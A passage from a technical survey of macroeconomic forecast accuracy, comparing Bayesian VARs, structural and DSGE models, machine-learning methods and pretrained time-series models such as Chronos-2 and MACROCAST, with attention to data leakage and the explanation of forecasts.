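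The adjustments also tended to be too large. Suppose a model predicts growth of 3 per cent and the outcome is 2. Adjusting the forecast to 2.6 is too small a change, adjusting it to 1.5 is too large but still reduces the error, and adjusting it to 0.5 increases the error. The 841 forecasts broke down as follows.

| Adjustment | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Right direction, too small | 46% |
| Too far, but still an improvement | 17% |
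| So far that it did harm | 11% |
| Wrong direction | 26% |

In the last three rows, 54 per cent of all cases, a smaller adjustment would have been more accurate.

The inflation figures matter most for Litterman's comparison. Forecasters' adjustments improved 59 per cent of the GNP deflator forecasts at one quarter, 72 per cent at four and 85 per cent at eight, the highest share of any variable at that horizon. Forecasters seem to have been good at spotting implausible inflation forecasts from their models. The VAR may therefore have done poorly on inflation partly because of these adjustments rather than the structural equations. The evidence is thin, with only four to six forecasts per team at the longest horizon, and it comes from later years and different teams than Litterman's comparison.

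### The rest of the 1980s

McNees also followed the Bayesian VAR, which its builders kept changing, to the end of 1989. Litterman found that adding the value of the dollar and a measure of share prices cut the year-ahead error for the deflator by 32 per cent in a test on past data, so the working model soon included extra variables. Sims revised the statistical method in 1987. The table compares the VAR with four forecasters who adjusted their models: DRI, Wharton, the University of Michigan and Georgia State University. Each ratio, calculated from McNees's figures, is the VAR's RMSFE divided by the average RMSFE of the other four, so a ratio below 1 means the VAR's error was smaller than their average.

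| Series, 1980 to 1989 | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Real GNP | 1.11 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Money supply | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Real business investment | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Nominal GNP | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| GNP deflator | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.13 |

The VAR's advantage lasted only for unemployment forecasts. Its forecasts of business investment were the most accurate in the early 1980s and the least accurate in the late 1980s, by a sizable margin both times. Its early success in forecasting output was due in large part to one deep recession that the other forecasters underestimated.

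Ray Fair's structural model allows a rare comparison because Fair did not adjust its forecasts by judgement after choosing assumptions about fiscal policy and conditions abroad. Between 1983 and 1989, the model's RMSFE for real GNP at one quarter was about the same as the average for forecasters who made such adjustments, and at eight quarters it was 26 per cent lower. For unemployment, it was 47 per cent higher at one quarter and 3 per cent higher at eight. An unadjusted structural model could therefore also beat the professionals on output, at least during an expansion. Fair's model and the VAR were tested over different periods, so these figures cannot be used to rank them.

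Webb looked for the cause of the bad inflation forecasts by simulating several five-variable VARs over 1977 to 1990. One, with lags chosen by BIC, forecast inflation significantly worse than a no-change forecast at every horizon. An unrestricted VAR with six lags did surprisingly well. Inflation was very persistent in those years, and the BIC model included only three lags of inflation and one of each other variable. Webb also found evidence that the coefficients of the price equation had shifted with two changes in monetary policy. Allowing for these shifts made the forecasts significantly more accurate, though a forecaster in 1980 would have had to recognise a new policy almost as it began.

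Bayesian VARs had a harder time competing with surveys than with any single firm. Zarnowitz and Braun (1993), in *Twenty-two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys*, found that averaging individual forecasts generally made them much more accurate. The average beat Bayesian VARs in most cases, and so did at least half of the individual forecasters. The VAR forecasts were simulated after the fact and, like Litterman's, did relatively well on real GNP and much worse on the deflator. Stock and Watson cited this study and McNees's when they credited Bayesian VARs with solid real-time track records, which was generous because both studies found that the VARs forecast inflation poorly.

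*Var Forecasting Models of the Australian Economy* (1988), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a result more favourable to VARs. Its best VAR was more accurate than the average of a business survey for five of seven variables in 1986–87. But the comparison covers only one year, and a forecaster would have had to know in advance which of the study's three VARs to trust. Their forecasts differed widely. Consumer prices rose by 9.3 per cent, while the VARs predicted 17.1, 8.6 and 3.6 per cent and the survey average was 6.7 per cent.

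### DSGE models against VARs

By the 2000s, structural models included a new kind, the DSGE model, but early versions were too simple to forecast with. Smets and Wouters (2007), in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, estimated a richer one with sticky prices and wages, consumption habits and costs of changing investment. They showed that its forecasts could compete with those of Bayesian VARs, and central banks began to take such models seriously as forecasting tools.

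The DSGE model explains seven quarterly US series: growth in output, consumption, investment and real wages, together with hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate. It has 36 estimated parameters, whereas a VAR in the same series with four lags has 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 lag coefficients. The DSGE model is therefore a very strong restriction on a VAR, and this alone can make it forecast better if the restriction is not too far wrong.

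Smets and Wouters first compared the models by marginal likelihood, which is higher for models that forecast well one quarter ahead. Its logarithm was −905.8 for the DSGE model, −1,131.2 for an unrestricted VAR with four lags, and −906.6 for a Bayesian VAR with four lags. The DSGE model and the Bayesian VAR were practically tied, but this result depends on the standard settings used for the VAR's prior. Smets and Wouters report in a footnote that tightening one of these settings raises the VAR's figure to about −896, which makes the data over 10,000 times as probable under the VAR as under the DSGE model.

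The second comparison used forecasts for 1990 to 2004 from models first estimated on data to 1989. One quarter ahead, the DSGE model and the Bayesian VAR improved on a one-lag VAR by about the same amount. At longer horizons of up to three years, where VARs were supposed to be weak, the DSGE model was considerably more accurate than both, and the Bayesian VAR did worse than the one-lag VAR. But economists had designed the DSGE model after seeing most of the data for 1990 to 2004. Litterman had warned about this problem in the 1980s. By then, most structural models had gained detailed energy sectors, which helped them forecast the economic data of the 1970s in later tests, but nobody had been using those models in the 1970s.

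Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers*, re-estimated the Smets-Wouters DSGE model and a Bayesian VAR at the date of every Greenbook from 1992 to 2004. They used only the figures published by then, which removed one advantage of hindsight. The Greenbook was the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepared before each policy meeting, and earlier research had rated it highly. The DSGE model's RMSFEs were similar to those of the Bayesian VAR and the Greenbook, and often lower. Edge and Gürkaynak cite similar findings for the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand.

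None of the three forecasts was good, so a model could forecast more accurately than the Federal Reserve's staff and still explain very little of what happened. All three had some ability to estimate growth and inflation in the current quarter but almost none from the next quarter onward, and combining them did not help much.

Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) compared a DSGE model with several statistical models in real time and found no overall winner. For output growth, single-variable autoregressions were typically the most accurate at short horizons and the DSGE model at long ones. For inflation, the reverse was true. None of the models was efficient, meaning forecasters could have predicted part of each model's errors from information they already had.

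### Calm decades and turbulent ones

Edge and Gürkaynak attribute poor forecasts more to the period than to the methods. From the mid-1980s until the financial crisis, output and inflation fluctuated much less than before, and the persistent, and therefore predictable, part of inflation almost disappeared.

The inflation equation used earlier to discuss Granger causality shows how good policy can bring this about:

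πₜ = 0.8πₜ₋₁ − 0.5rₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here π is the gap between inflation and its target, r is the gap between the policy rate and its normal level, and u is unpredictable. The table shows how much of inflation's variance anyone can predict one quarter ahead under each of three policies.

| Central bank's rule | Resulting inflation | Predictable share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| No response (r = 0) | 0.8πₜ₋₁ + uₜ | 64% |
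| Moderate response (r = 0.8π) | 0.4πₜ₋₁ + uₜ | 16% |
| Strong response (r = 1.6π) | uₜ | 0% |

The equation holds in all three rows. An economist who knew it exactly would forecast very well under the first policy, but their forecasts would be useless under the third.

Differences in accuracy should be easier to see in turbulent periods. To extend their comparison to 2009, Edge and Gürkaynak used the Blue Chip consensus, the average of about 50 private forecasts, because the Federal Reserve releases Greenbooks only after five years. Judgemental forecasts adjusted to the recession faster than model forecasts did, because people could read about failing banks before the effects appeared in quarterly data. The DSGE model and the VAR could also predict negative interest rates, which no professional forecaster at the time would have published.

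All of these comparisons end before the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, so their results on inflation come mostly from years when it was falling or barely changing. Federal Reserve policymakers, who could use judgement in their projections, still underestimated inflation at the start of the surge. In December 2020 their median projection for 2021 was 1.8 per cent, but the actual figure was above 5. The older rankings are a poor guide to which method would have forecast the surge most accurately, since the rankings of these same methods had already changed within the 1980s.

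### Theory as the centre of a prior

A forecaster can combine a DSGE model with a VAR. The Minnesota prior pulls a VAR's coefficients toward a random walk, which has no economic content. In 2004, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed the DSGE-VAR, which instead pulls the coefficients toward the values that a DSGE model implies.

The method works like the artificial observations that can stand in for a Minnesota prior. The forecaster takes T actual observations and in effect adds λT observations from the DSGE model, then estimates the VAR on both together. (Del Negro and Schorfheide used the averages the theory predicts for such data, so that no random noise came in with them.) In the simplest case, with one explanatory variable that varies equally in both sets of data, the estimate is

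(estimate from the data + λ × value implied by theory)/(1 + λ)

Suppose the data alone give an effect of interest rates on growth of −0.10 and the DSGE model implies −0.40. With 100 actual observations and λ = 0.5, the forecaster adds 50 artificial ones and gets −0.20. At λ = 0 the DSGE model has no influence, and as λ grows the VAR approaches it. A larger λ therefore gives the prior more weight, whereas a larger λ in the Minnesota prior gives it less.

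The forecaster can use the marginal likelihood to choose λ while estimating the DSGE model's parameters. A small chosen value indicates that the DSGE model's restrictions worsen the fit, even if that model alone would have forecast tolerably well. Del Negro and Schorfheide tried the method with a small model of output growth, inflation and the interest rate, and found its forecasts competitive with standard benchmarks.

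The main advantage of a prior based on a DSGE model is that it uses theory to set the expected effects of variables on one another, whereas the Minnesota prior centers those effects on zero. But forecasters must first build the DSGE model, and a bad one pulls many coefficients in the wrong direction together.

### Forecasts as evidence about structure

Central banks adopted DSGE models partly for purposes other than forecasting. The models' success against other forecasting methods is weak evidence that they reliably capture the dynamics of the data, although economists relied on it as evidence, as Edge and Gürkaynak describe. A Bayesian VAR, which contains no theory of households or firms, forecast about as well at short horizons, so the theory was not necessary for forecasts of that quality. A false restriction can improve forecasts by reducing sampling error, as Sims had already suggested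 about the large models of the 1970s.

A better test changes one part of the structure and leaves the rest alone. Matthes and Wang (2011), in *The Real Predictive Ability of New Keynesian Models*, compared the Smets-Wouters model with two versions of an older theory without sticky prices or wages. They found that some of these frictions helped forecast real variables such as output. This is evidence about particular assumptions, although another mechanism that produced similar delays might have helped just as much.

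Bad forecasts do not refute a structure either, as the central bank example shows. Under the strong response, the true equation and a false theory in which interest rates have no effect and inflation is pure noise both predict that inflation will be on target next quarter, and they have the same RMSFE. But they give different answers if the bank asks what would happen if it set the rate 1 point higher than its rule prescribes. Inflation would fall by half a point according to the true equation and would not change according to the false theory. Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasting ability in the calm decades is a poor way to judge models, and that a model that cannot forecast inflation may still give reasonable answers to such questions.

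This defence can be made for a false model as well as a true one, and it works only when nobody else can forecast the variable. In the early 1980s the commercial services predicted prices with about half the VAR's error, so inflation was more predictable than the VAR made it seem, and something in its price equation was wrong. A change of policy is a better test of a model than a long calm period. If the bank in the example stopped responding to inflation, the true equation would soon forecast much better than the theory of pure noise.

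### What carries over to a VARX

Hardly any of these comparisons involve a VARX. Litterman's model and the VARs that competed with the DSGE models treated every economic series as endogenous, so they needed no outside forecasts. Their results on lags, shrinkage and the value of theory largely apply to a VARX too, but they don't show whether a VARX would have forecast more or less accurately.

The large structural models and the Greenbook are the most similar to a VARX here. Commercial forecasters chose paths for the exogenous variables, and Federal Reserve staff assumed paths for interest rates and share prices. These were real ex ante forecasts, including any errors in the assumptions, so they show that a forecaster can supply such paths and still compete. They do not show how much the exogenous variables helped, because judgement also affected the forecasts. Fair's model is a closer comparison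 because Fair supplied outside assumptions and then did not adjust the equations, but those equations were structural.

In Litterman's experiment, adding share prices and the value of the dollar cut the inflation forecast error by about a third, more than most changes of method in this literature achieve. He treated both variables as endogenous, so the model forecast them itself. A VARX could have used their past values just as well to forecast the next quarter, but a forecast a year ahead would have required separate predictions of both variables.

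A proper test would compare three models on the same data vintages: a VAR without the extra series, a VAR that includes them as endogenous variables, and a VARX that uses forecasts of them published by each date. The difference in accuracy between the last two would show whether using the published forecasts helps. The test would be most useful for a small open economy, where treating foreign variables as exogenous is easiest to defend, but most of the long records it needs come from the United States, where that assumption is hardest to defend.

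## Forecast accuracy against machine learning and pretrained models

A VAR is linear, so if an extra point of unemployment lowers next quarter's inflation by 0.2 points when unemployment is 4 per cent, the model predicts the same effect when unemployment is 9 per cent. Trees and neural networks remove this restriction. A pretrained time-series model is a neural network already trained on many series from many fields, so a forecaster can apply it to a new series without estimating any coefficients.

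### Trees and neural networks

A regression tree sorts past observations into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment was below 4.5 per cent. Its forecast is the average outcome in the group that matches current conditions. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees.

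In 2021 Medeiros and three co-authors found that a random forest with a large set of macroeconomic predictors improved forecasts of American inflation, according to *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Goulet Coulombe and three co-authors published a broader comparison in 2022 and found that trees and neural networks could beat linear methods, mostly at longer horizons and near turning points in the business cycle, according to *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026). The size of the gains depended on the sample period and on how the researchers prepared the data and tuned the models.

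Regression trees approximate straight lines inefficiently. Suppose that next quarter's unemployment depends linearly on this quarter's, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. A tree that divides the range into n equal intervals misses 1/n² of the variance that the line explains, so it needs ten intervals to capture 99 per cent of that variance. With 200 observations, estimating the ten interval averages adds about 5 per cent to the mean squared error, compared with about 1 per cent for estimating the line's two coefficients.

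*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) therefore lets boosting use straight lines as well. In each round, the method fits a small tree and a line in one predictor, compares them on observations that neither used, and keeps the better one. From 2007 to 2019, its RMSFE one quarter ahead was 33 per cent lower than an autoregression's for American unemployment and 12 per cent lower for industrial production. The linear part produced most of both gains. For instance, new claims for unemployment benefit predict unemployment almost mechanically, and a VAR that included them could have used the same information. After 2021, the linear part made several forecasts worse, because some predictors pointed to a recession that did not follow the interest-rate rises of 2022.

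A neural network takes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to each, and passes the results to another layer of weighted sums. Without the nonlinear functions it reduces to a linear regression, so researchers can measure what nonlinearity adds by comparing the two. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for American unemployment one month ahead. It found that shrinkage was essential and that nonlinearity improved accuracy only a little. The study did not use real-time data, but accounting for data revisions seems unlikely to reveal a large benefit from nonlinearity.

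### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

A forecaster estimates a VAR's coefficients from the series to be forecast. A pretrained model instead applies a fixed function to the history of the series:

forecast = f(y₁, …, y_T; θ)

The builders of a pretrained model fit its parameters θ in advance, using a very large number of training series. For each series, they hide the last part, have the model forecast it, and adjust θ to reduce the error. Forecasting a new series without changing θ is called zero-shot forecasting.

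A pretrained model can forecast a new series because it has learned how to infer a series' behaviour from its history. Suppose that every training series follows an autoregression with one lag, and that the lag coefficients average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a new series, the coefficient estimated from its history is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.1. The shrinkage formula used earlier for the Minnesota prior gives a combined estimate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and a network trained to minimize squared errors on such series would learn to forecast in roughly this way. The training series therefore act like a prior, which may suit economic data badly. *A foundational model for macroeconomic times series forecasting and nowcasting* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that economics and finance make up only about 0.1 per cent of the training data for Moirai, a model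 from Salesforce.

Most pretrained forecasting models are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The model first rescales the series so that, for example, an interest rate and an employment total have similar magnitudes. Many models then cut the series into short segments called patches. A step called attention combines information from different patches by giving each a score and turning the scores into weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights depend on the data, unlike the fixed coefficient a VAR puts on last quarter's value, so the model can weight past data differently in a recession than in a calm year.

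Newer models produce quantiles, which describe a range of outcomes. Training for the 90 per cent quantile applies a penalty of 0.9 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when the forecast is a value that nine outcomes in ten fall below.

### Known future values in Chronos-2

Amazon's Chronos-2 can also use other series, which machine-learning researchers call covariates. The original Chronos accepted only one series at a time (Guerron, 2026, *Chronos-2*, slides). A forecaster gives Chronos-2 a table with one row per series, and some rows can extend into the future.

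| Row | Past values | Future values | Counterpart in a VARX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Supplied | Missing, and the model forecasts them | Endogenous variable |
| Share prices, past only | Supplied | Missing | Exogenous variable with lags only |
| Oil price, future assumed | Supplied | Supplied | Exogenous variable with its current value |

A marker shows Chronos-2 which values are observed and which are missing, according to *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). Time attention then combines the patches of one series, and group attention combines different series over the same period. Chronos-2 can therefore infer from the history in the table how inflation has moved with oil, and apply that relation to the assumed oil path. Its builders trained it for this largely on artificial data, generating single series and then linking them,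 some within the same period and some with a delay.

Because the model does not produce a coefficient on oil, the forecaster must run it twice, with and without the oil-price rise, and take the difference between the forecasts to find a dynamic multiplier. The model is nonlinear, so the multiplier can change with the recent history of the economy and the size of the rise.

*Chronos-2* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, reports that the model beat others by a wide margin on tasks with covariates. Its case studies come from energy and retail, where some covariates, such as a shop's promotions and holiday dates, are known in advance, unlike next year's oil price. In the tests on macroeconomic data below, the pretrained models received only past values, so these tests do not compare Chronos-2 with a VARX.

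Sharing information between series seems to help forecast prices. In a later paper, *Chronos-2* (2026), the model predicted components of a consumer price index about as well as standard single-series methods when it received one component at a time. When it received related components together, it beat the best of those methods in most cases, both 3 and 12 months ahead. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but they overstate the strength of the evidence because prices of different items move together.

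### Six pretrained models on 120 series

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, compared pretrained models with econometric ones on 120 monthly American series from FRED-MD, a research database from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They made pseudo out-of-sample forecasts up to twelve months ahead from 1985 to 2019, and divided each RMSFE by that of an autoregression with one lag.

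Of the six pretrained models in the main comparison, only Moirai, Google's TimesFM and the original Chronos were competitive with this benchmark. The other three were Lag-Llama, IBM's TTM and Nixtla's Time-GPT. Lag-Llama's one-month-ahead error on its worst series was more than seven times the autoregression's. The table gives each model's median error ratio across the 120 series and the ratio for its worst series. It includes two newer models that Carriero and his co-authors tested separately, and two hybrids.

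| Model | Median, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| Sum of 250 small trees | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.023 | 1.420 |
| Small neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.910 |
| Moirai, large | 0.999 | 0.978 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
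| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
| Bayesian VAR with Moirai | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 1.139 |
| Bayesian VAR with TimesFM | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 1.150 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 1.068 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 1.101 |

Among the older pretrained models, Chronos was slightly more accurate than the Bayesian VAR, while Moirai and TimesFM were slightly less accurate and forecast some series very badly. Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon, about 4 per cent below the Bayesian VAR's at one month ahead and 2 per cent below at one year. Further training on FRED-MD (fine-tuning) improved TimesFM and Moirai only marginally.

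Accuracy differed greatly between kinds of series, which the medians don't show. For interest and exchange rates, most models did worse than the autoregression at every horizon. For housing, TimesFM's median ratio a year ahead was 0.555, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007 to 2009.

An autoregression with one lag is also easy to beat on series with longer memory. In the comparison described earlier, Marcellino and his co-authors found that some American series need many more lags. The improvement might be smaller against an autoregression with lags chosen by AIC, but the comparison between Chronos-2 and the Bayesian VAR would not change.

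### Combining a VAR with a pretrained model

The hybrids in the table add a pretrained model's forecast to the Bayesian VAR's. The pretrained model uses the VAR's residuals, which are its errors within the estimation sample, to forecast its future errors. If the VAR forecasts inflation of 2.5 per cent but has recently been too low, the pretrained model might forecast an error of 0.2 percentage points, which gives 2.7 per cent.

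Most of the benefit was on the worst series. One month ahead, Moirai's highest ratio fell from 1.436 to 1.139 when it only corrected the VAR. The median improved by about 1 per cent compared with the VAR alone.

Carriero and colleagues attribute the gain to the errors of VARs and pretrained models being nearly uncorrelated at short horizons. But the correlations they report are between the models' RMSFE ratios across the 120 series. For the Bayesian VAR and TimesFM, this correlation is 0.07 one month ahead and 0.59 six months ahead. The low one-month figure means that the two models do well on different series. Their errors on the same series can still be related, since both will miss a sudden recession.

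Combining forecasts helps less when their errors are more closely correlated. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the RMSFE by √((1 + ρ)/2). The RMSFE would fall by 27 per cent with a correlation of 0.07, but by only 1.3 per cent with a correlation of 0.95. This is only a rough guide to the hybrids, which correct one forecast instead of averaging two, but their small gains look much more like those expected with a correlation of 0.95.

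In the results of Carriero and his co-authors, Chronos-2 has lower medians than either hybrid at every horizon and does better on its worst series, even though they call the hybrid the most accurate and robust approach. They did not report a hybrid that uses Chronos-2. A hybrid is still a sensible choice for a forecaster who already has a VAR and wants protection against a pretrained model's occasional absurd forecast.

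### Leakage from later data

These comparisons may overstate the pretrained models' accuracy, because their training data extend past the forecast dates. A model released in 2024 that forecasts unemployment from August 2008 may have been trained on the next year's figures. The training data of Lag-Llama, Moirai and TTM contain a large part of FRED-MD. Even if the builders removed every American unemployment series, a model could still learn what tends to follow the patterns of summer 2008 from other series that collapsed late that year. Such leakage could explain TimesFM's success with the housing collapse.

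Training a model on revised data can also leak information that no forecaster had at the time. *MACROCAST* cites evidence that the average revision to American GDP growth exceeds one percentage point at an annual rate.

To test how much hindsight could improve forecasts, Carriero and his co-authors estimated the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on all the data through 2022 and then "forecast" 1985 to 2019 again. Both models now beat the autoregression on most series and were much more accurate than the pretrained models. This shows that leakage can have a large effect, but it doesn't measure the effect on the pretrained models' results. The experiment probably exaggerates that effect, because the VAR has 721 coefficients per equation, all fitted to these particular series, while Moirai has one set of parameters fitted to 27 billion observations, few of them economic.

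The same problem affects language models. In 2024 Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici found that a language model's inflation forecasts were more accurate than those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. It is hard to be sure that such forecasts don't draw on training text about later inflation.

The cleanest solution is to test a model only on months after its release. Chronos-2 appeared in October 2025, so there is little more than a year of such data, which is far too little to judge year-ahead forecasts.

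### A real-time test

MACROCAST, a model by the same three researchers, avoids the problem because they controlled its training data. It has one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. The researchers first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and outliers, which took about a day on one graphics processor.

They then fine-tuned a copy of the model for every monthly data vintage. For each vintage, they estimated Bayesian VARs, a factor model and autoregressions on the data available at that date, and simulated artificial economies from them. They also rearranged blocks of that vintage's actual data. The fine-tuning takes nine minutes, so a forecaster could repeat it every month. Bayesian VARs supply 500 of the 2,100 simulated data sets, so much of the model's information about the economy comes from VARs.

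Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, train a transformer on actual data and millions of data sets simulated from an estimated DSGE model. The DSGE-VAR similarly adds artificial observations from theory to the real ones.

The MACROCAST test covers 123 series, with data vintages from August 1999 to December 2024. It compares each forecast with the figure published about six months after the month in question and excludes forecasts for January to June 2020. The table gives median RMSFE ratios, again relative to an autoregression with one lag.

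| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

Each forecast uses data up to the previous month, so the "current month" column corresponds to one month ahead in the earlier table. Chronos-2's ratio in that column is 0.952, close to the earlier 0.945, but its advantage at longer horizons is much smaller than in the earlier table. Different periods, benchmarks and data could all contribute to this difference, so it does not measure leakage.

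MACROCAST's median error is about 2 per cent below the Bayesian VAR's one month ahead and 3 per cent below it a year ahead. It matches Chronos-2 without any leaked data, which suggests that pretrained models can be useful without hindsight. Its design still involves some hindsight, because the researchers knew about recent decades when they chose how to transform each series and which kinds of artificial series to generate. Chronos-2 has a much larger lead over MACROCAST in housing, with a median of 0.762 a year ahead against 0.921. Leakage or a better model could explain this lead.

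Gains of this size are hard to confirm for a single series. Suppose a model's true RMSFE is 3 per cent lower than the benchmark's, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 300 forecasts one month ahead, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would average about 1.2. A one-sided test at the 10 per cent level requires 1.28, so more than half of such improvements would go undetected.

The results for individual series vary more than the medians.

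| Series, 1 month ahead | Bayesian VAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Industrial production | 0.962 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.557 | 0.874 | 0.863 |

The Bayesian VAR was much better than MACROCAST at forecasting unemployment and slightly better at industrial production. It failed with the federal funds rate, although the large Bayesian VAR of Bańbura and her co-authors beat a random walk for this rate one month ahead. *MACROCAST* suggests that the results differ because Bańbura and her co-authors modelled the interest rate itself, while the MACROCAST comparison used its monthly changes. A Bayesian VAR in levels would probably have done better against MACROCAST, at least for interest rates.

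The test also provides little evidence on how well the models forecast inflation over the next year, which a central bank may want to know. For most price indices, the models forecast the change in monthly inflation, not inflation itself. Such changes are almost unpredictable several months ahead, and MACROCAST's median ratio for prices is about 0.998 at horizons of three months or more.

### Turbulent periods

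MACROCAST's forecasts improved most on the autoregression's around the recessions of 2001 and 2008 to 2009. In calm years such as 2016 to 2019, the autoregression was hard to beat. This pattern did not hold in every turbulent period. MACROCAST forecast the federal funds rate badly in 2022 and 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised it steadily.

*Macroeconomics with Foundation Models* (Guerrón-Quintana, Kumar and Liang, 2026), as summarized in *MACROCAST*, compares Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. Fine-tuning it on a short macroeconomic sample made most forecasts worse. Leakage is a particular concern for the crisis results, because training on later data helps most when something unusual is about to happen. MACROCAST shows a similar pattern without leaked data, which makes the result more believable.

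The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has had more success with fine-tuning. *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents the bank's model, BISTRO, a transformer fine-tuned on its large collection of macroeconomic data. The model's attention covers all periods of all the series it receives, so other variables can influence a forecast directly. *BISTRO* (2026), an article in the bank's quarterly review, tests the model on the 2021 inflation surge, and according to *MACROCAST*, the model correctly predicted that the surge would last. But this is one episode, and the test does not rule out both kinds of leakage.

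Chen and colleagues found a similar divide between calm and turbulent years in Britain. They used gradient boosting to forecast inflation from the individual prices that statisticians collect for the consumer price index. Before 2020, a model based on inflation's own past was more accurate at every horizon from 1 to 24 months, but after 2020 the forecast from individual prices was more accurate at nearly every horizon.

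A forecaster cannot know in advance when such a period will begin. Chen and colleagues therefore combine three forecasts, one based on individual prices, one on macroeconomic series and one on inflation alone, and give more weight to whichever has recently been most accurate. The combination was about as accurate as the simple model before 2020 and more accurate at all 24 horizons afterwards. The weight on the individual-price forecast peaked in 2023, well after inflation had begun to rise sharply.

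Professional forecasters were slow to predict the surge in American inflation. In the first survey of 2021 they expected inflation of 2.2 per cent over the next year, but it turned out to be 7.3 per cent. The neural network in *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) would have forecast close to 4 per cent, but the professionals predicted the subsequent fall in inflation sooner than the network did. From December 2020 to November 2023, the network's forecasts were more accurate than a random walk's but only about as accurate as an autoregression's.

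Gradient boosting also did well at longer horizons in Agyekum and Obese's study of American inflation from 2000 to 2026. It was the only one of four machine-learning methods to show consistent skill 6 and 12 months ahead. Using real-time instead of revised data made little difference to accuracy, but this may not hold for other variables, because the consumer price index, which they were forecasting, is hardly revised.

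They also report that revisions changed which predictors mattered. A random forest relied heavily on a second measure of inflation, the price index for personal consumption, when it was given revised data, but barely used it when given real-time data. However, their figures show revisions of up to 11 percentage points to this measure, far more than ordinary revisions could produce. Changes in the index's base year are a more likely cause. If so, the real-time series contains false jumps that no forecaster would have taken seriously, and the change in the measure's importance is weak evidence about the effect of hindsight.

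### Scenarios and explanation

A central bank usually wants to explain its forecast. In a VAR, the forecaster can trace a change in the inflation forecast to particular data and coefficients. For a neural network, researchers often use Shapley values, which divide a forecast among its inputs by adding them in every possible order and averaging each one's effect. Suppose that employment data alone raise a forecast by 1.0 point, money data alone by 0.5, and both together by 2.1. Employment adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 1.3 points, and money's is 0.8.

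The division describes the network exactly, but not necessarily the economy. Montes-Galdón estimated two versions of the network that were about equally accurate. For the measure of trend inflation designed to predict the coming year, one version attributed most of the post-pandemic rise to real activity and employment, and the other mainly to the growth of money and credit in 2020. A policymaker could draw different lessons from them. Different VARs can also give conflicting explanations, but their coefficients and priors are easier to compare.

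The identification problem also affects scenario forecasts. If a forecaster gives Chronos-2 a path of high oil prices, the forecast is the same whether a war or a worldwide boom raised them, provided the other input data are the same. The structural VAR of Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer allows the forecaster to specify the cause.

Guerrón-Quintana and his co-authors have extended structural identification and scenario analysis to pretrained models, so VARs are no longer the only models that can do these tasks. Like VARs, pretrained models need identifying assumptions, because many combinations of structural shocks fit their one-step forecast errors equally well.

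A forecaster can also combine both kinds of model in one projection. If Chronos-2 forecasts inflation of 2.4 per cent and a structural VAR estimates that a supply disruption would add 0.5 points, the scenario forecast is 2.9 per cent. Adding the two is simplest with a linear VAR, because its estimate of the added inflation does not depend on the starting forecast.
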